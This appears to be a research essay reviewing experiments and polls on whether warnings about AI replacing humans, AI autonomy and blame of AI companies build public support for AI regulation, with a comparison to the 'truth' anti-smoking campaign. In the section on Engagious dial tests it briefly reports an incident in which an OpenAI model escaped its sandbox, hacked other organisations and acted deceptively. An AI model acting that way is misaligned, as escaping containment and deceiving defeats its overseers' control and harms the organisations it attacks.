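Researchers who study prejudice distinguish between realistic threats, which endanger a group's safety, jobs or resources, and identity threats, which endanger whatever makes the group distinct. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) applied this distinction to humans and robots. Participants were asked whether they agreed with statements about realistic threat, such as "In the long run, robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing," and about identity threat, such as "Technological advancements in the area of robotics are threatening to human uniqueness."

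A successionist message can contain both a realistic threat, such as being killed or losing one's income, and an identity threat. Hearing that a billionaire regards humanity as a bootloader for something better is an identity threat, even to someone who expects to live comfortably.

Either threat could make people want to restrict AI, though probably in different ways. People who fear for their safety have a reason to support safety tests or a ban. Those who dislike the blurring of humans and machines might prefer rules that keep the two distinct, such as labels on AI-generated text or limits on chatbots that act as friends. But they can also protect their sense of human uniqueness without any new law, by deciding that what matters about people is something machines lack. An identity threat may therefore build less support for regulation.

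People raise this worry without prompting. Francesco Ferrari and colleagues describe a study in which Kamide and others showed 900 Japanese people videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations. Many of the viewers' comments expressed fear that robots would be used for evil or would threaten human relations and identity.

### Humanlike robots that outperform people

Yogeeswaran's team recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 311 people. Each person watched a documentary-style video of about four minutes on advances in robotics, with an interview with a robot. The robot was either Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes, or NAO, which has a human shape but is plainly a machine. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as weightlifting, tennis and chess, while others heard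 only that the robots could do these tasks.

| Average rating | Android, outperforms humans | Android, no comparison | NAO, outperforms humans | NAO, no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1 to 7) | 4.88 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.49 |
| Identity threat (1 to 7) | 4.56 | 3.87 | 3.65 | 3.74 |
| Support for robotics research (1 to 10) | 5.12 | 5.94 | 5.85 | 5.21 |

When the robot was an android, telling people that it could outperform humans raised both kinds of threat by about 0.4 standard deviations and lowered support for publicly funded robotics research by about 0.3. These are large effects for an extra sentence or two. When the robot was NAO, the same claim had no significant effect on any of these measures, and support for research was, if anything, higher among people who heard it.

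In this experiment, the claim that machines are about to surpass humans did not alarm people on its own, although campaigners often assume it will. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected it to, and they suggest that viewers may have seen NAO as a useful device under human control. They acknowledge that the two robots may also have differed in other ways, such as how repulsive people found them. It is hard to know which robot today's AI resembles more, because a chatbot has no face but can hold a conversation more convincingly than either robot.

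The results also give some idea of which threat matters more for policy. People who saw more realistic threat supported robotics research less (a correlation of −0.45), and so did people who saw more identity threat (−0.30). But the two threats went together, with a correlation of 0.65, so some of the link between identity threat and support could really be due to worries about jobs and safety. A partial correlation estimates what is left when realistic threat is held constant:

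partial correlation = (−0.30 − 0.65 × (−0.45)) ÷ √((1 − 0.65²) × (1 − 0.45²)) ≈ −0.01

Among people equally worried about jobs and safety, those who felt that robots threatened human uniqueness were about as supportive of research as everyone else. The same calculation for realistic threat, holding identity threat constant, gives about −0.35. These are correlations, and opposing public funding for robots is different from wanting to regulate AI. Still, they suggest that campaigners should not count on people's sense that human uniqueness is under threat to win support for restrictions.

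### Robots that can disobey

In *Can we control it?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. One version presented the robots as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and the other presented them as able only to follow commands. The sample was 176 people, according to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a survey of research on robot security.

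Viewers of the autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater threat of both kinds, had more negative attitudes towards them, and were more opposed to robotics research. In a statistical analysis, both threats helped to explain these reactions, but realistic threat was often the stronger explanation. That fits the correlations from the earlier experiment, although in both experiments the researchers measured feelings of threat and did not assign them.

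This is the most encouraging of the robot experiments for campaigners who warn about loss of control, because the description changed an opinion on policy as well as a fear. But if the two groups were equal in size, each had only 88 people, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The video also combined independence with disobedience, so viewers may have reacted mainly to the disobedience.

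*Robocalypse?* describes a less clear-cut reaction among 163 German university students who read about a robot called VIVA. The researchers expected students to judge a more autonomous VIVA both more positively and more negatively. The students did not report more conflicting thoughts about the more autonomous version. They did say they felt more torn about it, but that difference did not hold in every analysis. Reading about an independent machine can apparently make some people curious as well as afraid.

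### A newer test with an AI assistant

The closest recent counterpart to these studies is probably a set of four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described a fictional "smart artificial assistant" called Corion, which does calculations and finds information. In three of the experiments, they varied whether Corion was autonomous. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time and once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat, while the other version could not turn itself on.

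In all three experiments, people who read about the autonomous version thought AI in general was more harmful, but their support for bans on advanced AI did not change significantly.

| Effect of describing the AI as autonomous, in standard deviations | 254 people | 741 people | 1,451 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived harm from AI | +0.28 | +0.24 | +0.11 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
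| Belief that AI deserves good treatment | +0.44 | +0.22 | +0.24 |

(The figures for the two larger experiments are calculated from the published test statistics.)

People who thought AI was harmful were considerably more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. In the largest experiment, describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived harm by 0.11 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of 0.58 were causal, support for bans would have risen by only about 0.06 standard deviations, too little to detect with 1,451 people. The experiment therefore can't show that fear has no influence on policy views, but it does make it unlikely that describing an AI as autonomous raises support for bans by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

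The contrast with Złotowski's robots may be partly due to the questions. One item on bans was about AI-enhanced humans, who are closer to the posthumans that Torres describes than to an office assistant, and another was about sentient AI. Corion was also unlikely to seem threatening, because it never disobeyed anyone. Everyone read that its boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped, which could have made people feel sorry for it.

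In these experiments, describing an AI as having a mind of its own made people think AIs should be treated better. Campaigners who quote successionists risk the same effect, because explaining why Sutton or others would welcome succession will probably require mentioning their belief that AIs could have minds or moral worth.

Pauketat and colleagues also tested the effect of describing Corion as sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. In their first experiment on sentience, with 256 people, this description raised both perceived harm and support for bans by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the next experiment, it did not affect perceived harm and slightly lowered support for bans. In the largest experiment, it affected neither. A campaign that tested a message about conscious machines only once could have adopted it because of an effect that later experiments did not replicate.

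### Whether the threat unites people

A threat to humanity might also help campaigners by making political and ethnic divisions seem less important. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested this idea in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, which reports six studies with 3,312 people. They argue that Christians and Muslims seem more alike when both are compared with a robot, and call the resulting sense of closeness to all humans "panhumanism". In *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020), they compare this effect to the plot of the film *Independence Day*, in which humanity unites against an alien attack.

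In one of the experiments, people read one of two articles. "Robots: Here to Stay?" described robots taking more and more jobs from humans, while "Robots: Just a Fad?" said that robots would never be able to do most human jobs. The 323 people who passed the attention checks then answered questions about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations.

Readers of the article on rising automation named fewer groups that made them anxious and fewer that they would not want as neighbours. Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations and only just significant (p = 0.044 and p = 0.048). These readers also showed less prejudice against immigrants, but that difference was not significant. The study had no neutral article, so the reassuring article may have increased prejudice, rather than the automation article reducing it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this.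 Their next study used a subtler reminder of robots and also found people more accepting of other groups. In another study, the reminder made people pay members of their own and other groups more equally in an economic game. Their last two studies supported panhumanism as the explanation.

Later research gives reason to doubt that a robot threat reliably brings people together. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) adapted the news pages from Jackson's experiments for a study of 400 people. Those who saw the more threatening version were less inclined to help members of other groups, but no less inclined to help their own. In a separate experiment with 270 people, a video based on Yogeeswaran's also made people less helpful. Neither experiment exactly replicates Jackson's work, because they measured willingness to help rather than prejudice. But if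 people felt closer to humanity as a whole, we would expect them to help strangers more.

How people imagine automation could explain some of the disagreement. IFOW's summary, *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, reports that countries with the fastest automation have high levels of prejudice. Jackson's team thinks this happens when jobs disappear gradually and nobody can see the cause, so workers compete with one another. They expect more solidarity when people can see a machine taking a person's place. Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* likewise connects automation with resentment of immigrants, whom many workers see as rivals for jobs. "They want to replace you" at least identifies machines as the replacement, but it also echoes conspiracy theories about ethnic replacement.

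The villains in a successionist message are human, unlike those in *Independence Day*. The message is a call to unite against AI companies and their owners, whom many listeners admire or work for. Feeling closer to humanity as a whole might make some listeners angrier at people who seem to have betrayed it, but none of these studies tested that or measured views on regulation.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* brought together people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. This shows that a broad coalition is possible, but the idea of replacement may not have created it. The declaration also covers children, monopolies and legal liability, and each signatory may have cared about a different part.

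### The survey in which 80% chose "does not replace"

The survey published with the declaration has the same problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters answered it online on 19 and 20 February 2026. They had to choose between two visions of AI, which the institute summarises as follows:

- **Statement A:** AI serves people and does not replace them. Humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and relationships have protection, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for harm.
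- **Statement B:** AI progress moves fast, without heavy rules. Safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

Statement A won by 80% to 10%, with support from 89% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters. In its heading for this result, the institute says voters reject the "race to replace" approach.

People could have chosen Statement A for any of its parts. A father worried about chatbots, a small-business owner who resents monopolies and a lawyer who cares about privacy would all have chosen it without ever having thought about machines replacing humanity. Statement B did not offer replacement as an option, so the 10% who chose it did not say they wanted machines to replace people, and the 80% who chose Statement A did not have to reject that idea. The institute's list of highlights describes the 80% as support for keeping humans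 in charge, with oversight and accountability, and doesn't mention replacement.

The other parts of Statement A were popular on their own in the survey's narrower questions. When people chose between human control and giving AI more independence for the sake of speed, 77% chose control and 11% independence. On legal responsibility for harm the split was 72% to 15%, and on preventing monopolies it was 69% to 16%. Support for Statement A was therefore only 3 points higher than support for human control alone. We can't conclude that the clause about replacement added 3 points or fewer, because each question offered a different alternative. But support could easily have been close to 80% without it.

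Two questions came closer to measuring opposition to replacement, though only in personal relationships. One asked people to choose between two views:

- AI should not replace meaningful relationships, and children deserve extra protection.
- AI should be free to serve as a tutor, coach or companion.

Respondents preferred the first view by 73% to 15%, but it again combined replacement with protecting children. In the other question, 72% agreed that AI should not supplant the relationships that give life meaning. A larger majority, 83%, agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. The survey provides no evidence that people object more to being replaced by AI than to losing control of it.

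The sample is good enough for such lopsided results. The institute weighted it by characteristics such as age, education and 2024 vote, and by how people did on attention checks, which asked about fictional politicians and policies. The margin of error is 4.7 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 435 people, so small differences between questions mean little.

The institute could easily have isolated the effect of the clause "and does not replace them" by showing half the sample Statement A as written and the other half the statement without it. With about 500 people per version and support near 80%, that test could have reliably detected a difference of about 7 points, before allowing for the weighting. It would not have tested the successionist message, because neither version includes the claim that anybody wants to replace people.

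### The Protect What's Human advertisements

The institute's advertising campaign could show how messages about replacement affect people outside a survey. Hardin announced on 9 February 2026 that Protect What's Human could spend up to $8 million, starting with a six- or seven-figure sum in each of Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news site, reported in March that the institute was spending $1.2 million in the state on television, streaming and online ads.

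The two ads, "Hands" and "Wisdom", are much gentler than the campaign's website. They show children riding bikes and playing guitar, farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood and parents talking to their children. The script says that tools have always made people stronger and faster but "never replaced the people who held them". The reason it gives, in the version Hardin quotes, is that a machine can't feel proud of its labour or give a boy moral guidance.

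In the script as quoted, viewers hear that machines have never replaced people, but not that anyone wants them to, so the ads are not successionist messages in the sense used here. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, did make that accusation when he told Cardinal & Pine that AI was "specifically being targeted as a human replacement", in jobs and as companions, therapists and lovers. He said companies were promising investors that AI would let businesses replace much of their workforce.

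The ads may reduce the identity threat that the word "replace" creates. A viewer who feels that AI threatens human uniqueness hears that machines can't feel pride or raise a child, which is the kind of thought that restores a sense of uniqueness. That may make the ad pleasant to watch and strengthen the viewer's attachment to what the campaign wants to protect. It could also make regulation seem less urgent, because viewers may see no need to protect things that machines can't do.

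Neither the launch announcement nor the March article reports any effect on viewers' opinions, and both appeared too early to provide much evidence of one. A before-and-after poll would not show whether the ads had changed opinion, because several of the five states were already debating AI laws, and those debates could have changed it too. Hardin also says that large majorities in all five already supported regulating AI, which leaves the ads less room to increase support. A convincing evaluation would show the ads in randomly chosen areas, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with their political ads, and compare opinion there with opinion elsewhere. To learn whether the accusation helps, the institute would also need to test a version of "Hands" that identifies who wants to replace the people in it.

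## Naming and quoting the people who build AI

Naming the people who build AI could make the threat easier to believe, because viewers would know whose plan it is and could look up what that person has said. Or it could just give viewers someone to dislike. No academic or advocacy group appears to have published a randomised test comparing a text that includes a real successionist remark with the same text without it. The closest evidence comes from two dial tests in which people heard about AI executives' warnings.

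### Executives' warnings in the Engagious dial tests

Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its script argued for AI safety rules. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

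Between the rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with this story. Most participants had not heard it before, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" because it gave a real example of dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July.

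After both rounds, it recommended a script in this order:

1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, as a sign of emerging problems.
3. Future problems, starting with people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and ending with AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Six government measures, including federal testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

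The idea is to gain credibility by talking about problems that already worry people, then use that credibility to introduce the larger risks. Engagious planned this from the start but had not expected to need a real incident to make those risks plausible.

An incident may persuade people better than a quotation does, but these tests can't establish that. Nobody randomly assigned participants to one script or the other, and the firm's summary gives no group sizes or dial scores, so we don't know how large a "sizable" effect was. The second script also differed in other ways. For example, it admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up films such as *The Terminator*. That admission alone may have made them less suspicious.

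It is also unclear whether the new script won any support for regulation. The Hugging Face story seems to have made catastrophic risks more believable, but that may not have added support, because first-round participants backed all six measures whether or not they worried about those risks. In the second round, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and, as in the first, preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

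The tests don't show that blaming a company fails either, since the more successful script also described something OpenAI's model had done. Listeners could hold OpenAI responsible without guessing what anyone there wanted.

Engagious made another change that is relevant to messages about replacement. The first script claimed that AI is making people dumber, which did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it had done that to them. In the second round, Engagious replaced that line with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, slightly more so among liberals. Listeners can agree with the new line without admitting anything about themselves. But it only beat a weak line from the first round, and participants may have taken it to mean anything from automated customer service to the loss of human relationships. It also puts the blame on the technology, without any claim that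 someone wants people replaced.

### Warnings and confessions

Listeners have to trust an executive's judgement to accept his warning that AI is dangerous. If an executive instead says he would welcome being replaced by AI, the remark is more like a confession, and they only have to believe that he said it and meant it.

Someone who thinks Sam Altman would say anything to sell his product will probably dismiss his warnings as hype. The same distrust might make them readier to believe that Altman was happy for machines to replace humanity, if they heard that he was. The conservatives' reaction to the three executives could therefore be a good sign for the successionist message. But if they rejected the warnings because the danger itself sounded far-fetched, an executive's confession that he welcomed it would probably sound far-fetched too. Engagious does not say why they rejected the warnings.

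People distrust reassurance about AI. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people about statements by "leaders in government and the technology industry". When these leaders said AI would not cause widespread job losses, 26% trusted them and 67% distrusted them. When they said AI would make the economy more productive and benefit everyone, 36% trusted them and 56% did not. The questions grouped politicians with executives, so we can't tell which group people distrusted. Many participants in the dial tests also disbelieved a "techno-optimistic" script's claims about health, food and the economy.

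A successionist remark may be more believable than either a reassurance or a warning, because it seems to harm the speaker's own interests. That would be worth testing with four versions of the same short text about AI:

- one with no remark
- one that says some people who build AI would accept being replaced by it
- one that quotes such a person without naming him
- one that quotes and names him

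Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of the accusation. Comparing the second with the third would show whether a quotation adds anything to a paraphrase, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the name. The researchers would need remarks by several people, since a test that quoted only Musk would largely measure what participants already think of Musk. They would also have to ask participants about regulation, because a remark can make people despise the speaker without changing what they want the government to do.

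### Executives' remarks about jobs

Campaigners who use "replace" to mean "take people's jobs" have much better quotations. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* collects several. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said at Davos in 2024 that AI models "are fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Altman said in 2015, "My job is to help people destroy jobs." In 2023 he told The Atlantic that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop".

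These remarks are on the record and come from men who run AI businesses, so they don't have the main weaknesses of the best-known remarks about humanity's future. But most are descriptions or predictions. Suleyman was describing what the tools do, and an executive can predict that jobs will disappear without wanting them to. Altman's 2015 remark comes closest to stating an aim, but he made it before OpenAI had built anything.

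Gizmodo also overstates some of its evidence. It cites Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, saying that his job was to create technology "such that nobody has to program". In the same passage, Huang said that everybody in the world was now a programmer, which sounds more like a boast about making programming easy than a threat to replace programmers. The headline exaggerates further by presenting all these remarks about work as threats to "replace humans".

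Several of the executives have since changed their tone. Earlier in 2026, Suleyman predicted AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, but he later stressed he had said "tasks" and not jobs. Altman told Reuters he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs would have disappeared by now. A campaigner could show the old and new remarks together and let viewers decide which to believe. This would be fairer than quoting only the old ones. It might make viewers angrier, but it could also persuade them that the danger has passed.

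### Trust in AI companies

Campaigners who attack AI companies hope that people who trust the companies less will want more regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 and found that people with less trust in AI companies did tend to support regulation more. They measured trust by averaging the answers to three questions: how far people trusted the companies, whether they thought the creators of large language models put safety before profits, and whether they thought the creators of an AI could control it.

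The researchers used a seven-point scale to measure support for slowing AI development, through public campaigns or government regulation, and support for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing development (a correlation of −0.41) and of bans (−0.26).

They then estimated how much each kind of trust mattered, holding constant the other kinds and characteristics such as age and politics. The table shows how many standard deviations support changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor. The second figure in each cell also controls for how dangerous people thought AI was.

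| Factor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27, then −0.14 | −0.11, then no significant link |
| Trust in governments | +0.23, then +0.16 | +0.20, then +0.12 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37, then −0.18 | −0.39, then −0.16 |
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |

Among people who thought AI was equally dangerous, those who distrusted the companies were somewhat more supportive of slowing AI down, but no more supportive of bans. This suggests that attacking Big Tech, as the Future of Life Institute does on its campaign page, may not build support for the page's call to end the development of superhuman AI.

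These correlations can't show what would happen if a message made people distrust the companies. Distrust may lead people to want regulation, but people who already worry about AI may also come to distrust whoever makes it. The first figure in each cell overstates the effect of distrust if fear of AI causes the distrust, while the second leaves out part of the effect if distrust makes AI seem more dangerous.

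Even on the generous assumption that the links are entirely causal, the effect would be small. Suppose an accusation lowered trust in AI companies by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a lot for one message:

change in support for slowing AI = 0.3 × 0.27 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations, or 0.3 × 0.14 ≈ 0.04 with perceived risk held constant

That is an increase of about 0.13 or 0.07 points on the seven-point scale. An experiment would need roughly 2,400 people per group to detect the larger effect reliably and almost 9,000 to detect the smaller one. A message that raised perceived risk by the same 0.3 standard deviations would increase support by about 0.15 points. Campaigners may still find it easier to make people distrust a company than fear AI, but that can't be settled from the survey.

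An accusation that made listeners more cynical about powerful people in general could lower trust in governments as well as in AI companies. A liberal participant in the dial tests expressed that kind of cynicism when she asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" People who trusted AI companies also tended to trust governments, with a correlation of 0.50. By the table's first figures, lowering trust in AI companies by one standard deviation would raise support for slowing AI by 0.27, but lowering trust in governments by the same amount would reduce it by 0.23, leaving a net gain of only 0.04.

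Americans didn't much trust either companies or governments when Bullock and colleagues' survey asked about them as parts of AI systems. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 3.42 for companies and 3.09 for governments. Even so, likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. A message that says only that AI companies can't regulate themselves would repeat what most voters already think.

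### Experiments that blame companies

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that adds blame to an otherwise identical warning and measures support for AI regulation. The closest experiments either combine blame with other things or measure a different outcome.

The example script for Blue Rose Research's videos combines an attack on "mega-corporations" with a generous plan to protect workers, and the firm measured support for Democrats. Its polling suggests that the attack would also appeal to some voters outside that party. When asked about profits from AI, 55% of people said that tech companies should not be able to make unlimited profits and should pay for the jobs AI eliminates, while 24% said companies should profit as much as the free market allows. Among Trump voters, the split was 46% to 30%.

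Trump voters were less convinced by the broader story behind the attack. When asked whether the country is rigged for the elite or mostly fair to those who work hard, 41% of them said rigged and 47% said fair, while 88% of Harris voters said rigged. Campaigners who want support from both parties might therefore do better to say what a company has done and what it should pay for than to present AI as another way for the rich to cheat everyone else.

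In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the warning about jobs did not by itself lead people to demand limits on big tech companies. Adding an explicit accusation might have done so.

Their petition results are also weak evidence that campaigners don't need to make people angry. The researchers offered an optimistic petition, a pessimistic one and a balanced one that asked politicians both to promote AI and to protect workers. Of the people who signed online, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. In the follow-up survey, people associated the balanced petition with anger and fear less than they did the other two. But very few people signed anything, and they may have preferred the balanced petition for its policies.

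The best evidence so far on whether the speaker's identity matters comes from Brodeur's experiment on AI's energy use, in which it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. But neither speaker was to blame for the problem, so we can't infer from this result whether a chief executive's own words would be more persuasive.

### The "truth" anti-smoking campaign

Campaigners can look to "truth", an American campaign to stop teenagers from smoking, for evidence that attacking an industry can change what people do. The American Legacy Foundation, created by a legal settlement between tobacco companies and 46 states, launched it nationally in 2000. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates social programmes, the ads used the tobacco industry's own past statements about its marketing and its efforts to obscure the health effects of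 smoking. In the best-known ad, "Body Bags", young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from tobacco.

Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) published the first big evaluation, *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between “truth” Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking*. They used annual surveys of about 50,000 school students from 1997 to 2002 to compare television markets that received different amounts of advertising. They measured the advertising in gross rating points, which are the percentage of the audience an ad reaches multiplied by the number of times it reaches them, so 100 points equal an average of one viewing per teenager.

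Students in markets with more advertising were less likely to smoke. CrimeSolutions reports that smoking among students fell by 7.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2002, to 18.0%. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that without the campaign it would have fallen by 5.7 points, to 19.6%. The campaign therefore accounted for about 22% of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. Smoking was already falling before the launch, so crediting the ads with the whole decline would overstate their effect more than fourfold.

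In the second evaluation, *The Influence of the National truth® Campaign on Smoking Initiation* (2009), Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues used yearly interviews from 1997 to 2004 with the same 8,904 people, who were 12 to 17 at the start. An extra 10,000 rating points, or about a hundred viewings per person, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke. The researchers estimated that the campaign had stopped about 450,000 young people from trying cigarettes by 2004.

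Few message tests measure real behaviour on this scale, but the markets that saw more ads weren't chosen at random and may have differed in other ways. The researchers adjusted for many of these differences, including cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control. CrimeSolutions rates the campaign "Promising" but advises caution, because local laws and school programmes may also have affected smoking.

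One study did assign the advertising at random, with a less encouraging result. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in seven communities, two of which received much more "truth" advertising. Students there were only modestly more aware of the campaign than students elsewhere, and their beliefs and smoking did not differ significantly. The experiment shows that paying for more ads doesn't guarantee that people notice them, but with so few communities and such a small difference in awareness, it could easily have missed a real effect on beliefs or smoking.

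The researchers instead compared individual students. Among those who did not smoke at the start, students who remembered seeing many "truth" ads had 25% lower odds of smoking two years later than those who remembered few or none. This is weaker evidence than the original experiment would have provided, because young people who dislike smoking may pay more attention to anti-smoking ads. One of the researchers also worked for the foundation that ran the campaign.

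The same study compared "truth" with "Think. Don't Smoke", a tobacco industry campaign in which wholesome teenagers explained why they didn't smoke. Students who remembered the industry's campaign well were no less likely to start smoking, and they were more likely to say they would smoke soon. The two campaigns differed in almost every way, including whether their sponsors wanted people to stop buying cigarettes, so the comparison doesn't show that a campaign has to attack the industry to succeed.

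### Did the accusation do the work?

The evaluations measured the effect of the whole "truth" campaign, so they can't show how much of that effect came from attacking the tobacco companies. The campaign also covered addiction, disease and the ingredients of cigarettes, and its designers marketed it like a fashionable youth brand.

Among students who had tried smoking or were open to it, Davis and colleagues found that those who remembered many "truth" ads had 29% higher odds of believing that cigarette companies try to get young people to start smoking. They had about two and a half times the odds of believing that a pack or more a day is harmful. Among students at low risk of smoking, the two beliefs rose by more similar amounts. The campaign's main targets may therefore have learned more about the danger than about the companies' motives. But if most of them already believed that the companies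 try to get young people to smoke, the ads had less room to increase that belief.

Beliefs about the industry seem to matter. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, a systematic review, describes a study by Hersey and others of states with aggressive campaigns against the tobacco industry. Young adults there had 60% higher odds of agreeing that cigarette companies lie, and also of agreeing that the companies target teenagers to replace smokers who die. People who held such beliefs disliked the industry more, and those who disliked it more had progressed less toward regular smoking. But smoking may also affect what people think of the industry, since smokers have a reason to think well of the companies they buy from.

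The effects may also fade. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* used data from 2002 to 2017 and found no link between the television ads students could have seen in their last year of school and whether they had started smoking by 19 or 20. The researchers suggest that the ads' effects may not last and that young people had been moving from television to social media, which the study did not cover.

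### Where the comparison with AI fails

Anti-smoking campaigns and campaigns for AI regulation differ most in what they want people to do. A teenager who resents tobacco companies can hurt them by refusing a cigarette, which is what the campaign wants. A voter who resents AI companies can stop using a chatbot, but to help create a regulator he has to care enough to vote on the issue or call his representative. None of the smoking evaluations described here measured support for new laws.

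The tobacco campaign also had better evidence for its accusation. It quoted the industry on how companies had treated their customers, and the deaths in "Body Bags" were already happening. A campaigner who quotes successionists is mostly citing individuals' opinions about a distant future, and would need to show that those opinions guide what the companies do. The executives' remarks about jobs are more like the tobacco quotes, because they concern the products the companies sell.

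Tobacco companies also had a familiar motive in wanting teenagers as customers. The "truth" campaign told teenagers that somebody was getting rich by making them ill. The AI equivalent is "they want to replace you to save money". If "truth" supports any version of the successionist message, it is that one. The claim that AI's builders want the human race to end is different because campaigners would first have to convince people that anyone has that motive.

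Finally, the tobacco campaigns could repeat their messages far more often. According to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, the original "truth" programme had a budget of $78 million in Florida alone. The Future of Life Institute has announced up to $8 million for a campaign that began in five states. With that budget and an audience of every voter, not just teenagers, the campaign seems unlikely to reach each person a hundred times.

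## Disbelief, resignation, rebuttal and partisan backlash

Repeating the message that AI's builders want to replace humans won't help if listeners reject it. Some may not believe it, and others may believe it but think nothing can stop the companies. An opponent may rebut it convincingly, or voters may start to associate it with the party they dislike.

Any of these could leave support for regulation unchanged (a null result) or reduce it (backlash). Researchers can't tell which happened from a survey that only asks people why they disagree with a warning.

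### Why people reject extinction warnings

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The group then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. It sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed by theme, counting some comments under several themes.

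| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Could the successionist message answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Probably not |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Only if a motive makes the danger more believable |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Partly, since people can already be working towards it |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | Yes, if those humans want people replaced |
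| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Probably not |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5.0% | Partly, since it no longer needs a motive of its own |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | No, and it might sound even more like a film |

About 11% of the whole sample raised the most common objection, that other problems are more urgent than AI. Younger dissenters raised it more often (43%) than older ones (28%), and many people mentioned climate change. Telling them what AI's builders want for humanity wouldn't make AI seem more urgent than climate change.

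The accusation is a better reply to people who trust in human control. One of them wrote that AI "will only do as programed", which isn't reassuring if the programmer wants machines to take over. Another could not see "why AI would want us to be extinct", but the successionist message doesn't require AI to want anything. Only about 30 people, or 3% of the sample, mentioned control, so the message would answer an uncommon objection.

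Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons. Someone can also reject the statement and still favour regulation, so answering objections to the statement may not change anyone's view of policy.

### A motive or a conspiracy theory

Accusing AI's builders of wanting to replace people should make a warning more believable if there is good evidence for the accusation, because something is more likely to happen when powerful people are trying to bring it about. Without that evidence, the accusation gives listeners one more claim to doubt.

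Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. The only part of the message these people find hard to believe is that AI's builders want to replace them.

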